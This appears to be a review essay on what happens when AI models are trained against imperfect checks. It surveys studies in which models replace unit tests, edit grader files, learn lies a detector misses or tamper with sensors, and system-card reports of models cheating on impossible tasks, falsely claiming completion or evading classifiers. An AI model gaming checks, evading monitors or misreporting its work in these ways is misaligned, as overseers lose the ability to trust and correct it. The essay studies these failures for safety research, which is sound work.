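A weak test helps little even when nobody trains against it. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%. Several decent tests can replace one very good test if their errors are independent. In the original example, a second independent test of the same quality would raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

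Real developers choose each new idea by looking at how earlier models scored, rather than at random, and they usually aim for the highest score instead of a bare pass. This is a search for models that do well on the test, so it brings back some of the pressure of training, though probably in a much weaker form. Choosing the best of 1,000 versions uses at most about as much information from the test as ten yes-or-no answers would give, while a single run in the coding experiments described below used about 100,000 verdicts. Machine-learning developers routinely choose between models by their scores on data the models were not trained on, and this inflates scores far less than training on the data does.

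Critics of the argument add that the models a developer would get without the penalty are not special. They argue that ordinary training is already related to the test, for better or worse, and that what matters is how likely a passing model is to be aligned and how many models the developer can afford to train. This is a fair account of the goal, but to act on it the developer has to know how training has changed the link between passing and being aligned, and a check used in training is a poor way to find out.

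### Why discarding every hack did not stop hacking

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared discarding detected mistakes with penalising them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems whose description named the function that would run the tests. By writing its own function with that name, the model could replace the real tests and collect the full reward for a wrong program. They ran each setting ten times and counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct programs, or if accuracy fell below half its starting level. Without any check, the model learned to hack in all ten runs.

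Wong and colleagues then used perfect labels to remove every hack before each update. Hacking still took over in four of the ten runs.

Part of the reason is that discarding an output does not discourage it. Suppose the model writes eight programs for a problem, of which two are correct, three are wrong and three are hacks. The table shows how strongly GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, would raise or lower the probability of each kind of program.

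| | Correct | Wrong | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Hacks discarded | +1.22 | −0.82 | no update |
| Hacks penalised by the full reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

If a penalty cancels the reward for a detected hack, training discourages the hack as much as an ordinary failure. If the developer discards detected hacks instead, their probability changes only as a side effect of training on the other programs.

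The other part of the reason is that a program counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests and was also wrong. Some programs replaced the tests but solved the problem correctly anyway, and others replaced the tests with ones that they then failed. Neither kind was a hack, so both stayed in the training data even when the labels identified every hack correctly. Training reinforced the correct ones as much as any other correct program, which also reinforced the habit of replacing the tests. On a problem the model couldn't solve, the same habit produced a hack. In one run that Wong and colleagues examined, programs of these two kinds came to make up most of what was left after screening.

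### How accurate a penalty has to be

A penalty only works if it makes honest attempts more rewarding than hacks. In these experiments, a program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, and usually lost 3 if it was flagged. If a check makes random mistakes 10% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25, because the model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking usually began, and the check wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts.

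If the check has error rate e and the model solves a share p of problems, a hack earns 0.5 + 3e and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p − 3e. Honest attempts therefore earn more only if e is less than p/2. The check has to be right more than 82.5% of the time for a model that solves 35% of problems, and more than 90% of the time for one that solves 20%.

This also suggests why easier problems help, since honest solutions then earn reward more often. When Wong and colleagues switched to an easier problem set, where the model could already solve 49% of problems instead of 20%, it learned to hack in only 60% of runs without a check, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems made little difference, so these problems did not simply delay hacking.

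Penalties based on two real checks, a probe of the model's activations and a much larger language model acting as judge, did much worse. Before training, the probe classified 76% of programs correctly and the judge 86%, but when Wong and colleagues penalised whatever these checks flagged, most runs still hacked. Simulated checks with random errors did as well or better, even one that was right only 70% of the time. That is a low standard, since hacking should still have earned more reward than not hacking under such a check. But the comparison fits the evidence from training on verdicts, in which random mistakes did far less harm than mistakes a model could learn to exploit.

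A judge's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to how well it would work in training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had nearly the same accuracy on a fixed set of programs, 85.7% and 85.2%. The policy trained with penalties from GLM 5.1, the generally more capable model, solved 19.4% of new problems, while the one trained with penalties from Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43% during the first three runs. Three judges that were not used in those runs lost 30–34% on the same programs, so adding another language model as a judge would still have missed many of the same hacks.

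### How hard to push

Wong and colleagues measured how much of the training signal came from the check by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. When this ratio was higher, fewer runs hacked (a correlation of −0.65). When the check was a probe, a higher ratio also went with more learned evasion, but the correlation was weaker (0.24).

Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking. The model had no need to evade the check, because hacking earned a high reward even with an occasional penalty. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it grow with the check's score, nearly every program lost some reward, and in 40% of those runs the model almost stopped solving problems.

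When a probe was the detector, discarding flagged programs instead of penalising them entirely prevented the model from learning to evade it. The model still used hacks that the probe had missed from the start, as one would expect from a filter, which leaves missed errors in place but does not train the model to produce new ones. Discarding had no such benefit when language models were the judges.

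Penalties can also change a model that isn't hacking. In one run, the probe flagged about 60% of programs at first, all of them false alarms. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and no hacking had appeared. The model had learned to avoid false alarms, which is useful, but training had also shaped it to get low scores from the probe, so nobody knows whether the probe would have caught a real hack.

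The researchers applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and could earn partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. The original probe threshold caught 18% of such answers and flagged 10% of acceptable ones. A lower threshold caught 75% and flagged 48%. The probe's accuracy barely changed, from 62% to 61%, but its J rose from 0.08 to 0.27. When the researchers used this lower threshold and easier questions, and discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, the rate of hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The share of good answers fell by 1.2 points. Discarding makes a high false-alarm rate less harmful, because a good answer flagged by mistake is lost but not punished. A low threshold also removes many of the near-hacks that remained in the coding runs.

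The other task was to write short biographies, and the model learned to invent facts because the reward favoured detail. Penalties from a stronger judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier subjects, cut the rate of hacking by 86.2 points. The best probe cut it by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of invented facts in its test data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training.

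Wong and colleagues report that no method removed hacking completely without reducing performance, and they recommend fixing the task itself where possible. All their results come from one small model, and they knew what the loopholes were.

Training a model against monitors that read its written reasoning can remove the signs of misbehaviour without removing the misbehaviour. OpenAI does not show its graders that reasoning, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

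### Cleaning the data before training

Discarding detected mistakes works better if it happens before the model has learned the habit of making them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files. One held the numbers and the target, and the model had to write an expression there that reached the target. The other tested the answer. A model could solve the puzzle or edit either file to make a wrong answer pass. This made it easy to measure how often models passed the test without being right.

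Khalifa and colleagues had filtered the worked solutions that led some models to tamper, which are described in the section on training. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nearly 190 of these were hacks. The filter could not have removed any hacks, because a wrong answer counted as a hack only if it passed the test. Developers often filter synthetic training data in this way.

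Khalifa and colleagues then compared remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hacked in over 96% of its answers by the end of training when they applied none.

| Remedy | Hacking | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to edit the test | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Below 20% | Levelled off near 40% |
| Telling the model to use the loophole during training, then dropping the instruction | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
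| Penalty for each hack | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing all hacks from the worked solutions | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

Instructions suppressed hacking fastest, but they also suppressed correct answers. Penalties worked more slowly and suppressed fewer correct answers. They took away a quarter, half or three-quarters of the reward for a hack, so a hack still earned 0.25 under the largest penalty, while a failed attempt earned zero. Solving the puzzle honestly earns more reward on average only if the model's success rate is above 75% with the smallest penalty or 25% with the largest, which may be why larger penalties worked better. As the penalty increased, the share of test-passing programs that cheated also fell on other tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a harder set of programming problems.

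Removing the hacks from the worked solutions requires a reliable check of each solution once, before training, whereas a penalty requires a check of every output throughout training. Checking was easy in this task because comparing the files shows whether the model has edited them. Most real tasks have no detector this good, and Khalifa and colleagues did not test penalties with an unreliable one.

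Their result seems to contradict that of Wong and colleagues, whose runs still hacked after the researchers had removed every hack. The results probably differ because the hacking had different sources. The Qwen model in Countdown-Code learned to hack from contaminated solutions and did not learn to without them, so cleaning the data was enough. Wong and colleagues' Qwen3-4B found the loophole on its own during reinforcement learning, and removing its hacks could not stop it from finding more.

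How thorough such cleaning has to be depends on the model. In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. With 5%, hacking started later in all three models. Llama-3.2-3B still ended up hacking about 80% of the time whatever the share, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and around 45–52% with the others. A filter that removes most hacks but not all may therefore only delay hacking in one model and reduce it in another.

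Another comparison suggests that intervening during training works better than suppressing hacking in the finished model's outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe further work on Phi-4-mini, which had learned to tamper with its evaluator. Researchers identified a pattern in its activations associated with taking shortcuts. When they reduced the reward for answers that showed the pattern strongly, tampering fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of answers and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. When they suppressed the pattern only while the model was writing its answers, tampering fell to 72.3%.

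### Lie detectors in preference learning

In these experiments, the check's verdict changed the reward directly or removed the output. Verdicts can also affect training less visibly, through the people who label data. Suppose a company gives its labellers an alarm that goes off when a model seems to be lying. The alarm only informs them, but their labels now depend on it, so training on those labels rewards lies that don't set it off.

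*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested the effect of using a lie detector to help label preference data. Cundy and Gleave built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the background. They trained a detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B using 5% of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2, because the simulated labellers preferred lies they did not recognise and would choose them over the truth about 73% of the time.

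A policy that lied without regard to the detector would earn 2 − 3t points on average, where t is the share of lies the detector catches. Such lying earns less than honesty once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But when Cundy and Gleave trained policies with GRPO, more than 85% of the answers were lies whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of the lies in the labelling data. The policies had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

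The outcome depended partly on the detector's catch rate. When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained policy's answers were lies, and when it caught 57%, 93% were. The change between these outcomes was abrupt, so a small change to the detector's threshold could decide whether a policy mostly lied or mostly told the truth. Allowing false alarms on one truthful answer in a hundred, instead of one in a thousand, raised the catch rate from about 68% to about 91%. A company that wants to spare its reviewers false alarms would prefer the lower false-alarm rate, which in this experiment tended to produce policies that lied.

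A penalty for straying from the starting model also mattered, mainly when the detector was weak. At a catch rate of about 68%, lying fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave increased this penalty, but when the penalty was small, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a catch rate of 91%, the penalty made much less difference. The starting model had already been trained for honesty, so staying close to it meant staying fairly honest. Developers can't rely on this effect if they start from a less honest model or use a very small penalty, as developers of reasoning models increasingly do.

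The third factor was how much the policy could explore. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, without having it write any answers. Policies trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic catch rates, and the lying rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. DPO gives a policy few chances to learn which lies the detector misses, whereas GRPO lets it try several answers to every question. However, developers who switched to DPO would usually get a weaker model.

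These results show that training against a check does not always fail. With a good enough detector, the policy became honest. GPT-4o confirmed this as an independent judge with access to the background information, and its judgements agreed with human labels 91% of the time. But part of the reason for this honesty may not hold in other settings. GRPO learned from a reward model trained on the labels, and Cundy and Gleave suggest that at a catch rate of 91% this reward model did not learn from the few undetected lies in its data. When they used a more powerful reward model with access to the true rewards, policies lied more at a given catch rate. They expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn that some lies go undetected, although larger models also make it easier to build accurate detectors. In their tests with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, size had no clear effect.

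Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in labelling only if it catches more than 90% of lies, keeping a strong penalty for straying from a trusted model, and holding back a separate check to see whether the policy has adapted. A detector was sometimes still useful after the policy adapted to it. Many lies from the policy trained with the 57% detector still scored much higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms.

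### Repairing the check after each failure

A developer who finds a flaw in a check can fix it and continue training. The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes an experiment in which researchers retrained language-model judges to reject worthless answers that had fooled them, then trained policies with the repaired judges. The mean number of missed errors per run fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. All eight collapses that had happened with the original judges disappeared. The repaired judges were much harder to fool, but still not safe. A search for new weaknesses found answers that they wrongly accepted 8.75–31% of the time, whereas earlier searches had found weaknesses with rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

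Repair also improves checks that run programs. Gupta and Joshi report that strengthening the graders for tasks in which models use tools cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks that models completed. On Zhang's leaky programming tests, repairing the 18 worst sets removed about half of the reward that wrong programs earned. But repairs can introduce false alarms. When language models wrote new tests to close gaps, 61.9% of the tests wrongly rejected the reference solution.

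Developers can also use a better check on some steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a perfect check on every tenth step meant that improvement was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing a collapse took a perfect check on every second step, and even then the models kept producing the feature that the faulty check rewarded. If a trusted check takes a lot of resources, using it on half of all steps saves only half of them.

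There is little evidence for any of these defences. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. None showed that one defence could handle random, systematic and exploitable mistakes together.

In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, describes an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what sensors such as cameras will record. If tampering with the sensors is easier than achieving the goal, the system may tamper. Suppose that people notice and improve the sensors each time. Each repair removes a form of tampering they could see, and the system goes back to doing its job because that is again the easier way to get good readings. ARC warns that such a system could work well for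 a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. The successful repairs would look reassuring until the system found a form of tampering that fooled every sensor.

ARC uses a test for prime numbers to illustrate how a check can be excellent on ordinary cases and fail on selected ones. Fermat's test picks a number a smaller than n and passes n if dividing aⁿ by n leaves the remainder a. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice, so repeating the test doesn't expose them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Below a million there are 43 Carmichael numbers and 78,498 primes, so a random number that keeps passing is almost certainly prime. But if someone searches for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return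 a Carmichael number. Mathematicians found tests without this flaw only in the 1970s, long after they had Fermat's.

ARC still sees a real case for hardening sensors. People could install many overlapping ones, have teams try to defeat them, and use other AI systems to look for weaknesses. They would only need a way to determine whether a given set of records might be the result of tampering, not a sensor that reliably detects tampering by itself, and they could treat any doubtful case as tampering. They could also watch for attempts to delegate the tampering to someone else.

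ARC objects that sensor readings are data in a computer, so a system that gained control of the computer could erase any evidence the sensors had collected. ARC also considers a world unstable if its most capable AI systems would tamper whenever they could and only the defences stopped them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could make those defences fail.

ARC would therefore prefer a method that recognises tampering from how a system arrives at its predictions, whatever the sensors record. A good reading that comes from doing the job has a different cause inside the system from a faked one, and a detector might be able to tell the two causes apart. This approach assumes that such differences are detectable in general. ARC has no clear example of two causes that nobody can tell apart, but it gives only about a 20% chance that a provable version of this assumption is both true and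 strong enough to rule out tampering.

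## Research output judged by human reviewers

One plan for making advanced AI safe is to have AI agents do more and more of the safety research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead a developer to release a dangerous system while sincerely believing it is safe, even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the work. In their argument, human reviewers check the research papers that the agents produce.

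### The argument

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of agents, each more capable than the last. People and the current agent study the next one and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer releases the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor, so an error in one assessment can undermine the later ones. They assume that the first agent isn't scheming, and they set aside the possibility that the research finds no way to align the next agent, because the developer would then know that the research had failed.

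The argument's first premise is that an assessment requires judgements in which people make systematic errors. A developer can't test a powerful agent by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results show about the agent itself.

Second, the argument assumes that developers will train agents on reviewers' approval of such work, which favours the mistakes that reviewers overlook. Finally, it assumes that nothing else exposes these mistakes before the developer relies on the assessment.

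Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect agents' errors to be hard to spot, even without training on reviewers' verdicts. Agents may make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test to the model taking it. They can produce more papers than reviewers have time to read, and may one day use arguments that people can't follow.

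Copies of one model share training and parameters, so their errors tend to coincide. An assessment that combines their papers can therefore be wrong even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is false and makes all ten wrong, the chance is at least one in twenty.

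### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success and answers that experts reliably agree on, while fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about them. The argument concerns only the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, since people judge many others well.

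| Task | Clear criteria? | Do people judge it reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding whether a picture shows a bus | No | Yes |
| Deciding what an honesty test implies about a model in real use | No | No |

Researchers trying to make models more capable usually have a benchmark to improve, which gives them quick and fairly clear feedback. Alignment research has more of the tasks in the bottom row. Tasks that look crisp can also contain fuzzy choices. For example, an agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the result.

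### Why trial and error may not help

Scientists have often misjudged evidence and later corrected themselves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. This kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues think it could fail altogether in alignment, because an over-optimistic assessment would be exposed when the agent is released, and by then the harm may be catastrophic.

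Developers do get feedback from today's systems, and the harm involved is tolerable. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions during internal use. Monitoring caught this in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. That figure leaves out anything the monitoring missed, but each caught case gives the developer a chance to correct a mistaken belief about the model.

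Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. They worry that methods that work on these models may stop working on models more capable than the people checking them. Experiments on weaker models can make this more or less plausible but can't settle it.

### How often current models cheat

Bowkis and colleagues cite two rates from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, as evidence that models already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when a coding task was impossible, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples.

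*I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a commentary on Anthropic's card, also reports that the model cheated 45% of the time by default, and adds that the rate fell to 12.5% when the prompt told it not to cheat. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had the same default rate, but the instruction reduced it only to 37.5%. All the rates in the commentary are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per rate. If so, 45% means 18 attempts, and small differences between models may be due to chance.

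Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports how often models cheated on impossible tasks involving a computer's graphical interface. With the instruction, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

The GPT-5.5 figure seems to have a narrower basis. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* attributes it to Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model on an impossible programming task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card describes the model as slightly more misaligned than earlier ones in most categories during ordinary coding work inside the company, with no evidence of severe misalignment.

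Both rates come from tasks that a model could not complete honestly, so they are probably much higher than in everyday work. Evaluators knew the tasks were impossible, so they could easily recognise the cheating. The figures therefore support the claim that models present failures as successes, but they provide no evidence that training has concentrated errors where reviewers don't look.

Cheating can also distort the measurements used in safety assessments. METR, which tests AI capabilities, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for the OpenAI model was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. The evaluators had caught the cheating, but they still had to make a fuzzy judgement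 that changed the result about 25-fold.

### What differs from human research

Journals and conferences also use reviewers to filter human research, so any difference from AI research must be one of degree. Authors who send a rejected paper elsewhere are doing something like resampling, and those who learn what reviewers like are in effect training on their verdicts.

Reviewers are also inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

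If committees disagree at random, their mistakes don't favour one kind of error over another, so this inconsistency doesn't quite support the argument. In the training experiments, random mistakes also usually did much less damage than mistakes a model could exploit. NeurIPS's reviewer instructions are a better example of a systematic blind spot. They ask reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line, so an error in a technical detail may get past any reviewer who follows them.

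Random mistakes by reviewers help anyone who can submit many papers. If each of 20 poor papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets in. Few human authors could write 20 poor papers, but AI systems can produce them cheaply. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could report the acceptances without disclosing the rejections.

Training makes the difference larger. A researcher may receive a few hundred verdicts from reviewers in a career, while the single training run on programming problems described earlier used about 100,000. What a researcher learns about pleasing reviewers mostly stays with that person, whereas every copy of a trained model has what the model learned. Researchers also usually have reasons to care whether a result is true, since they may build on it and rivals may try to disprove it. These differences make the second premise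 plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much more strongly AI research is optimised for approval.

### Research that benchmarks can score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on well-defined problems in alignment research. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. Each team tried to reduce one fault in a small model, such as deception or a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. It repeated this for up to 48 hours.

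Several precautions made it harder to score well without improving the model. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and a method scored zero unless it improved the model's score on every benchmark. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. They also ran Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to try to draw out bad behaviour. Petri had played no part in choosing the methods.

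For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark, and models treated with the selected methods did better than the untreated model in almost all the Petri audits. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. As in the earlier experiments, the results depended heavily on how easily the agents could satisfy the check without doing the task.

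Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. For all seven faults these researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably too high.

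Monitoring flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping random variation would raise its score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases agents wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved methods before training. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

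These are only the cases that the monitoring caught. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, also confirmed the flagged cases, so if it shares the agents' blind spots, the true rate would be higher than the measured one. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

There were too many methods for a human reviewer to rerun them all. Each agent therefore had to write a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, and a second monitor compared the paper with the code. This prevents an agent from inventing a justification afterwards, but it still relies on a model to notice discrepancies.

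People made the decisions that required judgement in this study. They chose the ten faults and the benchmarks, and they have to decide what good scores imply about a model's behaviour in use. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, citing Bowkis and colleagues.

Another experiment came closer to a chain of agents assessing their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so the comparison lacks the independent test that made the main results convincing.

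### Research that needs expert judgement

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended questions. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

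The agents had done all the engineering without help, including literature searches and hundreds of experiments. The reviewers objected to the agents' reasoning and choice of data. In one paper, the agent tested a few possible signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Reviewers had no trouble finding these errors, so the study does not support the idea that agents' errors already lie where reviewers are least likely to look. But these reviewers had spent months on the same questions and had their own answers to compare, which people assessing a new AI system would not have. Since the study did not include ordinary reviewers, it can't show how many of the errors they would have missed.

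Kirgis and colleagues also looked for deliberate distortion. Seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to select favourable results, but the agents instead dropped attractive claims in favour of negative findings. Sub-agents made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

The agents' responses to criticism fit the selection argument better. They could consult several AI reviewing tools, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents typically added qualifications and narrowed their claims instead of fixing the underlying weakness. One human reviewer found the resulting paper so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports. No training took place,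 so these were one model's habits, but training on reviewers' verdicts would reinforce such habits if they raised the scores.

The agents' own review tool rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds, but this does not show that the AI reviews were a better check. Both papers were bad, so a tool that rejected everything would have produced the same record. The review tool's J cannot be calculated without its pass rate for good papers.

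The evidence comes from only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, most of the same failings appeared.

### Proofs that a machine can check

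Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as an example of a crisp task, but they list convincing false proofs among the errors of current models. A proof is either valid or not, though a long one can be hard to check. In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematics manuscripts written by AI, only some of which had machine-checked proofs. Human readers have to find the errors in the rest, and the errors most likely to remain are those that look right to a mathematician.

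A proof checker is a program that verifies that every step of a proof follows from fixed logical rules. This removes almost all errors of reasoning, but the checker verifies only the formal statement that someone has written in its language, and that statement may not match the intended problem.

The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. Someone might write it formally as "for every number n there is a number p such that, if p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are both prime". This looks right but is trivially true, because choosing p equal to n makes the condition false, and an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof checker would accept that one-line proof, but the conjecture would remain open.

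Faulty formal statements are often easier to prove than the real problems, so they can be heavily over-represented among successful proofs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 very hard problems have a faulty formal statement, and a model proves half of those and 1% of the others. About half of its roughly 20 accepted proofs are then of the wrong statement, although only 2% of the statements were faulty.

A person can usually check a formal statement much faster than a long proof, although the statement may rely on definitions that also need checking. Alignment researchers can't reduce their question to anything as short and exact, because nobody has formally stated what it means for an agent to be honest or safe.

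### Two proposed ways out

Bowkis and colleagues think that training agents directly on human feedback won't solve the problem, because approval is a poor sign of correctness on these tasks. They consider two alternatives.

One approach is generalisation, which means training an agent on a related task that people can judge and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design good new ones. But an agent that learns to predict flawed tests may learn their flaws. Developers also can't measure whether the skill has carried over, because they can't judge the harder task. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts generalisation or a better way to judge that task.

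Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, and some people expect training on a widening range of checkable tasks to produce good judgement elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing, so developers have been able to train for it directly. In the two 2026 studies of AI researchers, agents running on the same model beat experienced researchers' first ideas when benchmarks supplied the score, but failed when they had to decide what counted as good evidence. The studies differed in other ways too, so they give only weak reason to doubt that such skills carry over.

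The other alternative, scalable oversight, aims to improve the judgement itself. Developers could choose reviewers more carefully, train them better, or give them interfaces that point to the important decisions. Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures to fall short, and look instead to methods that break a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one crucial point.

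Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the agent under assessment. Breaking up the question helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, and it is unknown whether they do in alignment research.

The answers must also be combined. Debate in its original form breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other, as with the ten papers that share a theory. Existing methods don't handle this dependence satisfactorily. Engineers who build safety cases for other technologies have proposed diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, which could help with known dependencies. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

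Researchers can test both approaches on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only experts can judge, to measure how much a method helps non-experts. They also suggest using research projects completed after a model's training data ends, and exercises in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers while another team looks for them. These exercises are a form of seeding and have the same limits.

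## Whether errors selected to pass a check are deceptive without intent

In the argument about automated research, agents' mistakes end up where reviewers don't look, although no agent is trying to hide anything. Some people would call these mistakes deceptive, and others would call them ordinary errors. They may agree about what happened and disagree only about the meaning of "deceptive", which philosophers, biologists and AI researchers define differently.

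### Definitions that require intention

A dictionary definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe what is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), this is too broad because it would include a white object that looks red in a certain light, and a person who passes on an honest mistake. The traditional philosophical definition is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that someone comes to believe the falsehood, but it doesn't require a statement. For example, a person can deceive a thief by packing a bag as though for a holiday.

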